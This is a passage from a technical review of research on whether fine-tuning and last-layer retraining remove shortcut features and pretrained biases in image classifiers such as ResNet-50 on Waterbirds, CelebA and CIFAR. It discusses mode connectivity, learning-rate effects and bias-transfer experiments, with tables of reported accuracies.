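A unit that responds to both a watermark and printed text on clean cartons does get a gradient. That gradient depends on how the text relates to the labels, so the unit's response to the watermark may go up or down. Even a unit with frozen weights can behave differently after training, because training on clean images changes the earlier layers that supply its inputs.

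Normalization layers are another exception. Batch normalization, which ResNet-50 uses after every convolution, subtracts a running average from each channel and divides by a running standard deviation. During ordinary fine-tuning, both statistics adapt to the refinement images without any gradient. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images but outputs 10 when a tag is present. If 1% of the original training images had the tag, normalization originally turned the 10 into about 7. Once the statistics reflect only clean images, the 10 remains 10, so the tag's signal becomes stronger. These layers also make silent units less common, because they center each channel on zero before adding a learned shift.

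Spurious features are also rarely completely absent. A dark border can look a little like a gray frame, and a reddish mole can look a little like a colored patch. If the spurious input in the two-input classifier is 0.01 instead of 0 for an untagged horse, the gradient becomes (−0.263, −0.0026). The spurious weight now changes, but a hundred times more slowly than the core weight, and it increases here. Training reduces the shortcut only if the faint signal appears more often with the other label.

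The optimizer affects how much these faint signals matter. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that weight's typical recent gradient size, so a weight with a tiny, steady gradient moves about as fast as any other. A weight whose gradient is exactly zero from the start of fine-tuning still doesn't move. Adam's steps can also leave the span of the training inputs, so the least-squares result no longer holds exactly.

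In a linear model, a weight with zero gradient doesn't change, however large the learning rate. In a deep network, large steps can change the early layers so much that silent units become active or lose the signal they used to detect, and experiments on image classifiers confirm that the learning rate matters. Liu and colleagues point out that adding enough random noise to the weights must destroy any backdoor, since the result is equivalent to training from scratch. We cannot tell from the gradient argument how much disturbance is enough or how much useful knowledge survives it.

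### Old abilities under a thin layer of change

Fine-tuning can leave an old ability largely intact even when the training data activate it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small transformer networks that process strings of symbols, not images. In one experiment, they took a network that had learned to count the letter "a" and fine-tuned it to count "b". The training strings usually or always contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the network could answer by counting "a" and adding one.

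When the original training had included very little counting of "b", the network learned something close to a small added step, which Jain and colleagues call a *wrapper*. After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the original learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability. A linear probe could still read the number of "a"s from the network's internal features. With a learning rate ten times higher, the probe found less of this information in some cases.

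They also trained language models on simple children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists again, between 44% and 88% of these models' stories had one, depending on how the researchers had suppressed the twists. A model that had never learned to write twists reached 31%. Some of the fine-tuned models had never fully stopped writing twists, so part of this lead existed before the retraining.

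Counting letters and writing stories are very different from recognizing skin lesions, and the fact that an ability returns quickly does not show that every part of it survived. But there is some related evidence from images. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues found in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023) that image classifiers trained on pictures with artificial colored boxes could still rely on the boxes after fine-tuning on clean pictures.

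## When does fine-tuning change which cue a model uses?

Whether fine-tuning on clean images removes a shortcut depends heavily on the learning rate and on what else the network has learned. Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned networks that relied on artificial spurious features, which they call *cues*. Small learning rates left this reliance in place, while large ones removed it but also lowered accuracy on clean images when the fine-tuning set was small. They also proposed a way to tell from the weights alone that fine-tuning has changed what a model relies on.

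### Mechanistic similarity

Two classifiers can be equally accurate on the same test images while one recognizes birds by their shape and the other by the background. Lubana and colleagues tell such models apart by changing one property of the images at a time. A model ignores a property if randomizing it doesn't raise the model's average loss. Two models are *mechanistically similar* if they ignore the same properties.

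The result depends on which properties the tester changes. Two bird classifiers, one using beaks and the other using feet, count as similar if the tester randomizes only the background and the whole bird. The definition also doesn't measure how much a model relies on a property. If changing the background lowers the original model's accuracy by 50 points and the fine-tuned model's by 5, both still depend on the background, so by this definition fine-tuning hasn't changed the mechanism. The accuracies that Lubana and colleagues report in their experiments do show such differences.

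### Straight lines between networks

The weights of a network are a long list of numbers, so anyone can blend two networks of the same design number by number. For weights θ₁ and θ₂, the blends are

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1. The two networks are *linearly connected* if no blend has a higher loss than the corresponding average of the two original losses, (1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂). A rise above that average is called a *loss barrier*.

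A barrier can appear between two networks that compute exactly the same thing. Take a network with two ReLU units,

f(x) = max(0, ax) + max(0, bx).

The network outputs the absolute value of x with weights (a, b) = (1, −1) and also with (−1, 1), because swapping the two units doesn't change the output. Halfway between these settings, the weights are (0, 0) and the output is zero for every input. Lubana and colleagues therefore reorder the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible before they look for a barrier. Finding the best order is computationally infeasible for large networks, so they match one layer at a time and may not find the best order.

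"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" conjectures that two networks must use different mechanisms if no reordering of their neurons makes them linearly connected. If this is right, a loss barrier that remains between a model and its fine-tuned version under every reordering would show that fine-tuning had changed the mechanism.

The absence of a barrier shows much less, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, also points out. Suppose every training image has equal values on a core and a spurious feature, and a linear model should output 2 for the input (1, 1). The weights (2, 0) use only the core feature, and the weights (0, 2) use only the spurious one. Every blend of the two, such as the weights (1, 1), also outputs 2, so there is no barrier between the two models even though they rely on entirely different features.

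### What Lubana and colleagues proved

The proof covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose output is the average of those units. It assumes that both models fit the training data perfectly and that they rely on features of different complexity, measured by the number of straight-line pieces needed to separate the classes. Under these conditions, no reordering of the neurons makes the two models linearly connected.

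The theorem shows that different mechanisms imply a barrier, which is the converse of the conjecture that a barrier implies different mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues nevertheless present it as confirming the conjecture in a simple case. Part of the argument does help with the conjecture, because it shows that two networks are linearly connected if the same units are active on the same images in both. But Lubana and colleagues do not prove that two networks that ignore the same properties must also have the same units active.

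In experiments on deep networks, Lubana and colleagues found that the loss rose along the straight line between a network trained with cues and one trained without them, even after they reordered the neurons, but stayed low along simple curved paths. Earlier theory implied that some continuous low-loss path exists whenever the networks have enough spare neurons.

A barrier between two models may not mean that they use different features. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) compared fine-tuning runs that differed only by a small disturbance to the weights during training. It found barriers between such runs for ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer, and they were higher when the disturbance came earlier. The study compared losses and didn't test which features each run used, but there is no obvious reason why runs on the same images should end up with different shortcuts. A barrier after fine-tuning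 is a good reason to test the model on altered images, but it can't replace that test.

### The cues and the four test sets

Lubana and colleagues added cues to three image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the cue is a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position depends on the label. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the box's color gives the first digit of the class number and its position gives the second. The third dataset, Dominoes, joins each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing whose class has the same number.

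These cues are more informative than the watermarks and patches in the previous sections. A watermark on cartons indicates only one class, but a network can use the box to identify every class.

Four versions of the test images show whether a model uses the object or the box. The table gives the expected CIFAR-10 accuracy for a model that uses only the object and for one that uses only the box.

| Test set | Change to the images | Model using only the object | Model using only the box |
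|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | No box | High | About 10%, by guessing |
| Cue | Box in the position for the label | High | Nearly 100% |
| Randomized cue | Box in a random position | High | About 10% |
| Randomized image | Box kept, but the picture replaced by a random one | About 10% | Nearly 100% |

The label in the last test set belongs to the box, not the picture that now surrounds it, so a low score is better.

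### Fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images

In the main comparison, Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on 47,500 images, with the cue on 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of them. They kept the remaining 2,500 images (250 per class for CIFAR-10) free of cues and used them to correct the model. The results below are percentages for networks trained with the box on 80% of images, except for the last row, which is for a new network trained only on the 2,500 clean images.

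| Method | No cue | Cue | Randomized cue | Randomized image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | 65.1 | 81.8 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| New last layer, then full fine-tuning | 64.4 | 63.8 | 18.8 | 48.0 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |
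| Training from scratch | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.7 |

With the lowest learning rate, the network classifies 69.9% of ordinary images correctly, so it can recognize the objects. Adding a correctly placed box raises accuracy to 98.4%, while adding a randomly placed one cuts it to 15.7%. Much of that 15.7% is luck. If one random box in ten happens to be in the right place and the network gets 98.4% of those images right, it gets only about 6.5% of the others right. On 90.9% of the randomized images, the network names the class the box points to, so it usually follows the box even when the picture shows something else.

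After last-layer retraining, the network followed the box less often, but still did so on about half of the randomized images. Its accuracy on ordinary images was almost 5 points lower than with low-rate fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues developed the method with balanced sets, but the retraining images here all lacked a box, so this isn't a test of the method as they used it.

The fourth row gives results for the remedy that Kumar and colleagues proposed for distorted features. The box still matters here, since accuracy falls to 18.8% when it is in a random position. Comparing only the scores with and without the cue would miss this, because they are almost the same, at 63.8% and 64.4%.

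Only connectivity-based fine-tuning and training from scratch produced networks that did not rely on the box. The network trained from scratch did not rely on it because its training images contained no boxes, but its accuracy on ordinary images was 22.5 points lower.

The comparison includes no scores for the networks before correction, so it shows how much reliance remained after each method but not how much each method removed.

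### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

Connectivity-based fine-tuning deliberately moves the network to weights that have a loss barrier between them and the old ones. It minimizes a sum of three terms,

L = L_clean + L_barrier + (1/K) L_invariance,

where K is the number of classes.

The clean term is the ordinary classification loss on the 2,500 images without a cue. It keeps the network accurate.

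The barrier term measures the loss of a random blend of the current and original weights on images from the original training set, which has the cue. It penalizes the distance between that loss and 1. This pushes the blend's loss up, but only to 1, because a classification loss can otherwise grow without limit.

The invariance term applies to the features just before the final layer. For each class, it averages these features over images from the original training set and over clean images, then penalizes the squared distance between the two averages. The two sets can show different objects, so the method doesn't require the same photograph with and without the box. If the term reaches zero, the box no longer shifts the average features of a class, but it could still shift the features of individual images in ways that cancel out.

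The comparison in the table is unequal because two of these three terms use images with the cue. The other methods had only the 2,500 clean images, while connectivity-based fine-tuning also had labeled images from the original training set and required knowing which cue was the problem. The user in Linhardt and colleagues' scenario couldn't run this method, because they downloaded the model and have no access to its training data. A user who has such images could also use them in other ways, such as to build a balanced set. Lubana and colleagues don't compare their method with any outside method that had the same images.

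They tested leaving out one of the two extra terms. The table gives accuracy with a randomized cue, then with a randomized image, for networks trained with cues on 80% of images.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 69.5 / 9.7 | 23.0 / 27.9 | 65.9 / 11.9 |
| No barrier term | 66.3 / 23.5 | 11.3 / 95.1 | 63.5 / 30.1 |
| No invariance term | 68.1 / 9.7 | 23.5 / 36.7 | 22.2 / 6.9 |

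On CIFAR-10 and Dominoes, even without its barrier term, the method does far better than fine-tuning on clean images alone when the cue is randomized. So much of its advantage there may come from fine-tuning on images that contain the cue. The CIFAR-100 results are stronger evidence for the barrier term, because without it the network's predictions followed the cue on 95.1% of randomized images.

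Without the invariance term, the Dominoes network learned to treat clothing that matched a label as evidence against that label. It scored 71.3% without the clothing cue but only 20.1% when the clothing matched the label. This still satisfies the barrier term, because the old and new networks respond differently to the cue.

Lubana and colleagues describe the full method's networks as completely invariant to the cues. This is close to true for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100, where a correct cue doubled accuracy from 34.6% to 69.3%. When the cue had been on 90% of training images, the corrected network still followed it on 46.0% of randomized images, compared with about 1% for a network that ignores it.

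### When plain fine-tuning was enough

In a separate experiment, Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned networks on all of CIFAR-10 without boxes, about 20 times as many clean images as in the main comparison. They used ResNet-18 and VGG-13, an older convolutional design, and trained for 100 passes through the data at several learning rates. At small and medium rates, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original and kept responding to the box. At a large rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned network clearly ignored the box.

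More clean images don't guarantee that fine-tuning will succeed if each training step is small. Linhardt and colleagues' results fit this. Their fine-tuning worked on digits at the original learning rate and failed on skin lesions at a thousandth of that rate, although the two tasks also involved different networks and artifacts.

Fine-tuning with even a small learning rate changed which cue the network used when every image in its original training had contained a box that revealed the label. This network had learned nothing about the objects, so it could only guess on images without the box. Its errors on them were large, and fine-tuning had to teach it a new way to classify images. A network that has seen some images without the box already recognizes objects fairly well, so it makes smaller errors on clean images. The weights for the box also get little or no gradient, because the box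 is absent.

The main comparison shows a milder version of this effect on CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy with a randomized box rose from 23.6% to 49.6% as the share of training images with a box went from 60% to 90%. Fine-tuning weakened the network's dependence on the box more when that dependence was stronger to begin with. But this trend did not appear at a learning rate of 0.001, nor on CIFAR-100 or Dominoes, so it would be unwise to count on it.

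### What a large learning rate costs

Large steps also overwrite useful features. When Lubana and colleagues used a large learning rate on the 2,500 clean images, the networks relied little on the cue but often did poorly on ordinary images. They left these results out of the table, explaining that such fine-tuning is practically the same as training from scratch. If so, the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 could approach 22.4 points, the gap between training from scratch and fine-tuning at a rate of 0.001. The missing results would have helped users judge whether some rate between 0.01 and the largest one removes most of the shortcut without losing too much accuracy.

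Whether fine-tuning changes which cue a model uses may depend on the pretrained model. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) studied language models and found that the same fine-tuning learning rate damages some checkpoints more than others. Pretraining usually ends with the learning rate gradually falling, which leaves the weights at a "sharper" point, where small changes raise the loss more. Models fine-tuned from such checkpoints forgot more, and their internal features changed more. Downloaded models have usually been through this stage.

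Some of the loss in clean accuracy may be temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), language models lost accuracy on old facts while learning new ones, and they lost more with a larger learning rate. They regained part of that accuracy once they had learned the new facts. If image classifiers behave similarly, which neither study tested, measuring clean accuracy too early would exaggerate how much a large learning rate reduces it.

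### Natural images and vision transformers

As of October 2026, no study seems to have repeated the learning rate experiment with a natural spurious feature and an artifact-free refinement set. Several recent studies are similar, but each differs in an important way.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct support for large learning rates. They trained many networks at different rates and found that higher rates led to less reliance on spurious features. One network was a Swin Transformer pretrained on ImageNet. It is a *vision transformer*, which divides an image into patches and learns how much each patch should influence the others. Higher rates improved its worst-group accuracy on CelebA, with similar results on Waterbirds.

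Their explanation relies on counterexamples in the training data, such as a waterbird on land. Networks tend to learn the easy spurious feature first, and large steps quickly widen the gap between their class scores. Suppose one image in ten is a counterexample, and the network follows the spurious feature on all of them. If its scores for the two classes differ by 1, each counterexample has a loss of 1.31 and each other image 0.31, so counterexamples contribute 32% of the total loss. If the scores differ by 5, the losses are 5.01 and 0.007, and counterexamples contribute 99%, so training concentrates on them.

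An artifact-free set has no such images, so this explanation can't account for what Lubana and colleagues saw. Their large learning rates probably worked by disturbing the weights enough to break the old mechanism. Barsbey and colleagues also studied how a shortcut develops during training, not how to remove one from a trained network. Their result is encouraging for someone with a balanced set but offers little to someone whose images never show the artifact.

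Another idea is to raise the learning rate only in the layers responsible for the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for those layers by training two copies of a network side by side. The copies shared some layers, which learned only from clean data, while the second copy's other layers learned from data with a spurious correlation. In the four ImageNet-pretrained designs they tested, including the small vision transformer DeiT-Ti, no single block of layers accounted for the whole shortcut. In DeiT-Ti, about 80% of the encoding of a watermark arose in the two blocks after the input layer. For the link between gender and hair color in CelebA, 59% arose in the last block before the final layer.

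They then retrained three of the designs, either tripling the learning rate of one or two blocks or cutting it to a third. Their measurements helped predict when these changes would reduce reliance on the shortcut, but the right choice depended on the dataset and the design. The retraining data still had the spurious correlation, so the experiment doesn't show which layers to adjust when the data are clean.

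Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. One *attention head*, a component that weighs the patches of an image, focused on the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, in 61.5% of 200 chest X-rays. After 15 passes of full fine-tuning on X-rays at a learning rate of at most 0.00002, the head focused on that corner in 62.5% of the images, including 121 of the 123 where it had done so before.

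Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that fine-tuning may entrench the shortcut, but a change of one percentage point is only two images, and the average strength of the focus fell slightly. The text was also still in the fine-tuning images, so nothing in training would have discouraged the head from focusing on it. It also isn't clear that the head is part of a shortcut. It already focused on the corner before the network had learned anything about X-rays. Switching it off in a separate X-ray classifier changed only 5% of the predictions, with no significant difference between images where it focused on the corner and images where it didn't.

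## Does a pretrained bias survive fine-tuning on a new task?

A pretrained bias can survive fine-tuning on a new task, sometimes even when researchers choose the new images to counteract it. In other experiments, fairly small changes to the fine-tuning images made the final model much less biased.

Both findings concern *transfer learning*, in which a developer adapts a *source model*, trained on a large dataset, to a different *target task*. The new task usually has its own labels, so the developer replaces the final layer. This breaks the link between a copyright tag and the label "horse", but the internal features may still respond strongly to the tag. Pasting the tag onto a picture still shifts the features by δ, which changes the new scores by Wδ. If the new layer's weights W start out random and the target images never contain the tag, training does little to change Wδ. The tag can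 then raise the score of a label it never appeared with in either dataset.

ImageNet models show this effect without anyone planting a bias. They associate a round yellow shape with the class "tennis ball". Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, adapted an ImageNet model to CIFAR-10, which has no tennis ball class, and then overlaid a yellow shape on every test image. The model's predictions became heavily skewed toward some classes, while those of a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 stayed almost evenly spread. A chain-link pattern had a similar effect. The skew appeared after both last-layer retraining and full fine-tuning, even though CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

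### Biases planted in the source model

Salman and colleagues also added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, without changing their labels, so that they could control the strength of the bias. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images, adapted it to several target datasets without the square, and measured how often adding the square turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. A square can also cause errors by covering part of an object, so they compared the results with those for a source model trained on unaltered ImageNet.

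The bias transferred consistently with last-layer retraining, and less strongly with full fine-tuning. Putting the square on more of the dog photographs made the source model more sensitive to it, but the adapted models showed no such trend. This may be because part of the source model's reliance on the square was in its final layer, which transfer discards.

They then put the square on target images at random, so that it was equally common in every class. Full fine-tuning on this balanced set removed the bias, but last-layer retraining did not remove it completely.

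Two further experiments used natural features. In the first, the source model learned to tell dogs from cats using pictures from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, chosen so that people appeared with dogs but not with cats. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, all without people. Whichever layers they trained, the model was still highly sensitive to the presence of people.

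The second experiment used CelebA portraits, with age as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Each dataset had 10,000 images.

| Dataset | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased source | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Unbiased source | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Target with women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Target with 80% women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
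| Target with 50% women | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Gender does not predict age in any of the three target sets, but models adapted from the biased source were still more sensitive to gender than models adapted from the unbiased source. This was true for all three sets, with both last-layer retraining and full fine-tuning.

The last two target sets provide the strongest evidence that a balanced set can fail. The source model had already learned to classify faces as young or old, so the experiment is closer to correcting an existing classifier than to teaching it a new task. Salman and colleagues show the size of the remaining effect only in charts, which makes it hard to compare with other studies.

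### Correcting the fine-tuning images

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained every layer of a ResNet-50 in all their experiments and chose the learning rate separately for different tasks.

The researchers first tested whether models inherit a bias. One source model had learned to classify gender in CelebA, and three control models had each learned to recognize hats, bangs or chubby faces. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,024 images to detect one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the *false positive rate*, the share of people without the attribute whom the model wrongly labels as having it.

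Starting from the gender model produced more bias than starting from the most biased control for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags), but not for the other seven. Models were more likely to inherit the bias if the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning images, or if it was harder to learn than gender. The estimates of these two relationships are imprecise because they come from only 22 observations.

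The difference between the gender model and its control shrank with more fine-tuning images, disappearing at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags. Both models may still have been biased at that point, because the fine-tuning images contained a correlation with gender that they could learn.

More fine-tuning images did not always help. In a test on COCO, Wang and Russakovsky selected images whose objects were strongly correlated with gender. Increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 10,000 of these images widened the difference between the gender model and the control. They suggest that the model kept learning the correlation because it was so useful on these images.

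Their main experiment changed how often the attribute appeared with each gender. In the original eyebags task, women made up 20% of the people with eyebags. The table shows the results when the researchers raised this share in the fine-tuning images, either by collecting different images or by reweighting the existing ones. The source model was MoCo, a network pretrained without labels. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random person with eyebags higher than a random person without them. The gap is the false positive rate for men minus the rate for women, in percentage points.

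| Women among people with eyebags | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 | 0.892 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.886 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

Collecting different images worked better than reweighting, which can't add new examples of women with eyebags. With new images, the gap almost disappeared before the set was fully balanced. The small drop in AUC may be partly due to the test images, which kept the original correlation, so using gender improved a model's score.

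Wang and Russakovsky needed larger changes to reduce the gap when they fine-tuned on 128 images instead of 1,024. On COCO, they took a model pretrained on photographs of places and fine-tuned it on 5,000 images to recognize chairs. Raising the share of women in the chair pictures from 20% to 40% cut the gap from 2.4 points to 0.2 and left the AUC unchanged at 0.84. However, the trend was less regular on COCO than on CelebA.

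These experiments do not show how much of the bias came from pretraining. Images in which 80% of the people with eyebags are men can teach a model to associate eyebags with men, even if the source model made no such association. Making the fine-tuning images more balanced may therefore have prevented the model from learning a new shortcut, as well as weakening an old one. The comparison between the gender model and the controls isolates the effect of pretraining better, but it doesn't test balanced images.

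Wang and Russakovsky also studied source models that had never seen one variety of an object. A small change to the fine-tuning images can correct this weakness. They fine-tuned an ImageNet model on 128 images to recognize household objects from around the world, and tested it on Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection. When the share of fine-tuning images from Dollar Street rose from 10% to 20%, top-five accuracy rose from 8.4% to 21.7%. A source model trained on more diverse images reached 13.1% with the original 10%. This problem differs from a shortcut because the model has to learn a missing feature rather than stop using an existing one.

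### Do the two findings conflict?

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference to the frozen layers in Salman and colleagues' experiments. This fits the yellow square results, where a balanced set worked with full fine-tuning but only partly with last-layer retraining. But the biases from natural features persisted even when Salman and colleagues trained every layer, which doesn't fit this explanation.

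The content of the target images explains more. The dog and cat photographs contained no people, and one of the CelebA target sets contained no men. These sets resemble artifact-free sets, since the spurious feature never varies in them. Wang and Russakovsky's correction experiments always included both men and women, so a reliance on gender could show up in the training error.

This leaves the balanced CelebA sets, where the two studies do seem to disagree. The amount of data can't explain it, because Salman and colleagues used 10,000 images and Wang and Russakovsky used about a tenth as many. Several other differences might:

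- Salman and colleagues' source model had learned to use gender for the same task that it faced after fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky's source models had learned other tasks.
- The training may have been too short. With batches of 1,024 images, the 20 passes that Salman and colleagues list for CelebA come to only about 200 weight updates. Their peak learning rate of 0.05 was within the range that Wang and Russakovsky tried, so it was probably not too low.
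- ResNet-18 may be unusually prone to this problem. When Salman and colleagues repeated the yellow square experiment on CIFAR-10 with other network designs, all of them seemed more robust than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning.

The two studies also set different standards for success. Salman and colleagues ask whether a biased source still makes any difference, while Wang and Russakovsky ask whether the bias can fall substantially without much loss of performance. A correction that reduces a gap from 46 points to 5 would succeed by the second standard even though the bias persists by the first.

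Running the balanced CelebA test with a ResNet-50 and longer training would help distinguish between these explanations. It is already fairly clear, though, that a developer who knows the spurious feature should include it in the target images, balance it across the labels and train all the layers, but should still test the final model for the old bias.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) found that pretraining can help a model cope with unfamiliar kinds of images but generally doesn't protect it from biases in the fine-tuning data. It also found that fine-tuning on a very small, unvaried set without the bias could produce a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, varied set with it.

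*SWiFT* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing bias in trained models, reports less encouraging and inconsistent results for full fine-tuning on a balanced set. The researchers conclude that reweighting the data is not enough once a model has learned strong spurious correlations. Last-layer retraining generally gave less bias and a higher AUC than full fine-tuning, the opposite ranking to the yellow square experiment. However, its AUC was still poor in some cases, so neither procedure is reliably better.

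Pretrained models can still be worth using despite these risks. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks were usually more accurate overall, and disadvantaged groups benefited in particular, but the gaps between groups did not consistently shrink.

### Ordinary fine-tuning on chest X-rays

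Many developers fine-tune on whatever images they have, without removing or balancing anything. The chest X-ray study by Muhumuza and Kalenzi tests this situation, because its X-rays still had hospital annotations during fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning barely changed the share of images in which one attention head paid more than twice as much attention to the annotated corner as to the center (61.5% before, 62.5% after).

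They also tried fine-tuning only the last two transformer layers and the final classification layer. The share of affected images fell to 61.0%, or one image fewer. But this attention head is in the eighth of twelve layers, so its attention depends only on frozen layers and should not have changed. A difference of one image may therefore be measurement error.

Full fine-tuning somewhat weakened the head's focus on the corner. The average ratio of corner to center attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2, compared with 34.8 after partial fine-tuning. A larger change would have been surprising, because there were only 200 fine-tuning images and this layer's learning rate was roughly half of an already low maximum.

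There is good evidence that the head responds to the annotations. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi filled in the corner with realistic tissue texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in the affected images and hardly changed in the others. The evidence that the annotations influence a diagnosis is weaker. When they switched off this head and two others in a separate X-ray classifier, 9.8% of predictions changed on affected images and 11.7% on the rest. They conclude that other parts of the network must also encode the annotations, but the same result would occur if the classifier didn't use the annotations.

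The bias that survived fine-tuning was therefore a response to marks in the corner, and it is unknown whether fine-tuning on clean images would weaken it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi propose testing this by fine-tuning on image sets of equal size with and without annotations.

Some pretrained biases are invisible, so a developer wouldn't know to balance the data for them. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that image networks encode traces of the camera and of JPEG compression. They also found that these traces interfere more with recognition when they correlate more strongly with the labels or captions used in pretraining. The study did not test whether fine-tuning on a new task removes this sensitivity, and how the sensitivity affects such tasks remains an open question.

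## When is retraining only the last layer enough?

Retraining only the last layer is enough when the network already computes a usable core feature and the refinement set is balanced. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it then does about as well as methods that retrain the whole network. It works less well when single neurons respond to both the core and the spurious feature, or when the images contain a second, unbalanced spurious feature.

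### Core features with too little weight

Retraining only the last layer takes little compute. The argument for it is that ordinary training teaches a network the core features but gives them too little weight in the final layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on different versions of Waterbirds. They measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a uniform grey background.

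| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of birds on their usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All birds on their usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Half of the birds on each background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the second row never saw a waterbird on land during this training, and it did very badly on ordinary images. When the background was removed, it recognized the birds about as well as the network trained on balanced images. It had learned to recognize the birds but gave more weight to the background.

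Some of this knowledge came from pretraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the network on Waterbirds from random weights, a new last layer reached only 53.9% accuracy on the worst group. With ImageNet features never adapted to Waterbirds, it reached 88.7%. Pretraining mattered much less on CelebA, which has over 30 times as many training images. There, a network trained from random weights still reached 85.0%.

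### How Deep Feature Reweighting works

Deep Feature Reweighting starts from a network with ordinary training and a separate set of labeled images that the network has not trained on. It then replaces the final layer in four steps:

1. Run the images through the network and save the internal features φ(x), which for a ResNet-50 are 2,048 numbers per image.
2. Draw a balanced set at random, as large as the smallest combination of label and spurious feature allows.
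3. Rescale the features to a common range and fit a logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it by fitting the layer on half of the images and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half.

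The method needs few images, but someone has to label the spurious feature in each one. Each draw takes the same number of images from each of four groups, so the smallest group limits its size. In the Waterbirds validation set, that group is 133 waterbirds on land, so each draw contains 4 × 133 = 532 images. For CelebA, it is 182 blond men, so each draw contains 728.

The table compares the results with Group DRO, the method for which Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds. Group DRO trains the whole network, gives more weight to groups with high loss, and requires a label for the spurious feature in every training image.

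| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both datasets. Some loss is expected because these averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

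The quality of the starting network made surprisingly little difference. One Waterbirds network, trained with a stronger penalty on large weights, had a worst-group accuracy of only 24.1%, and a new last layer raised this to 88.0%. How the last layer was fitted mattered more. Omitting the penalty in step 3 lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.9% to 87.7%. On CelebA, averaging three fits instead of using one raised it from about 85% to 88.6%.

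Kirichenko and colleagues also tried resetting more of the network to random weights and training those layers on the balanced images.

| Layers retrained | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The networks in the bottom row had to learn everything from a small validation set, so their results are not evidence against full fine-tuning. When the researchers instead fine-tuned all layers of an ImageNet network on the balanced images, it reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. That network had never trained on the main datasets, so its results don't show how well full fine-tuning would correct a network that had already learned the shortcut.

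### Why the refinement set has to be balanced

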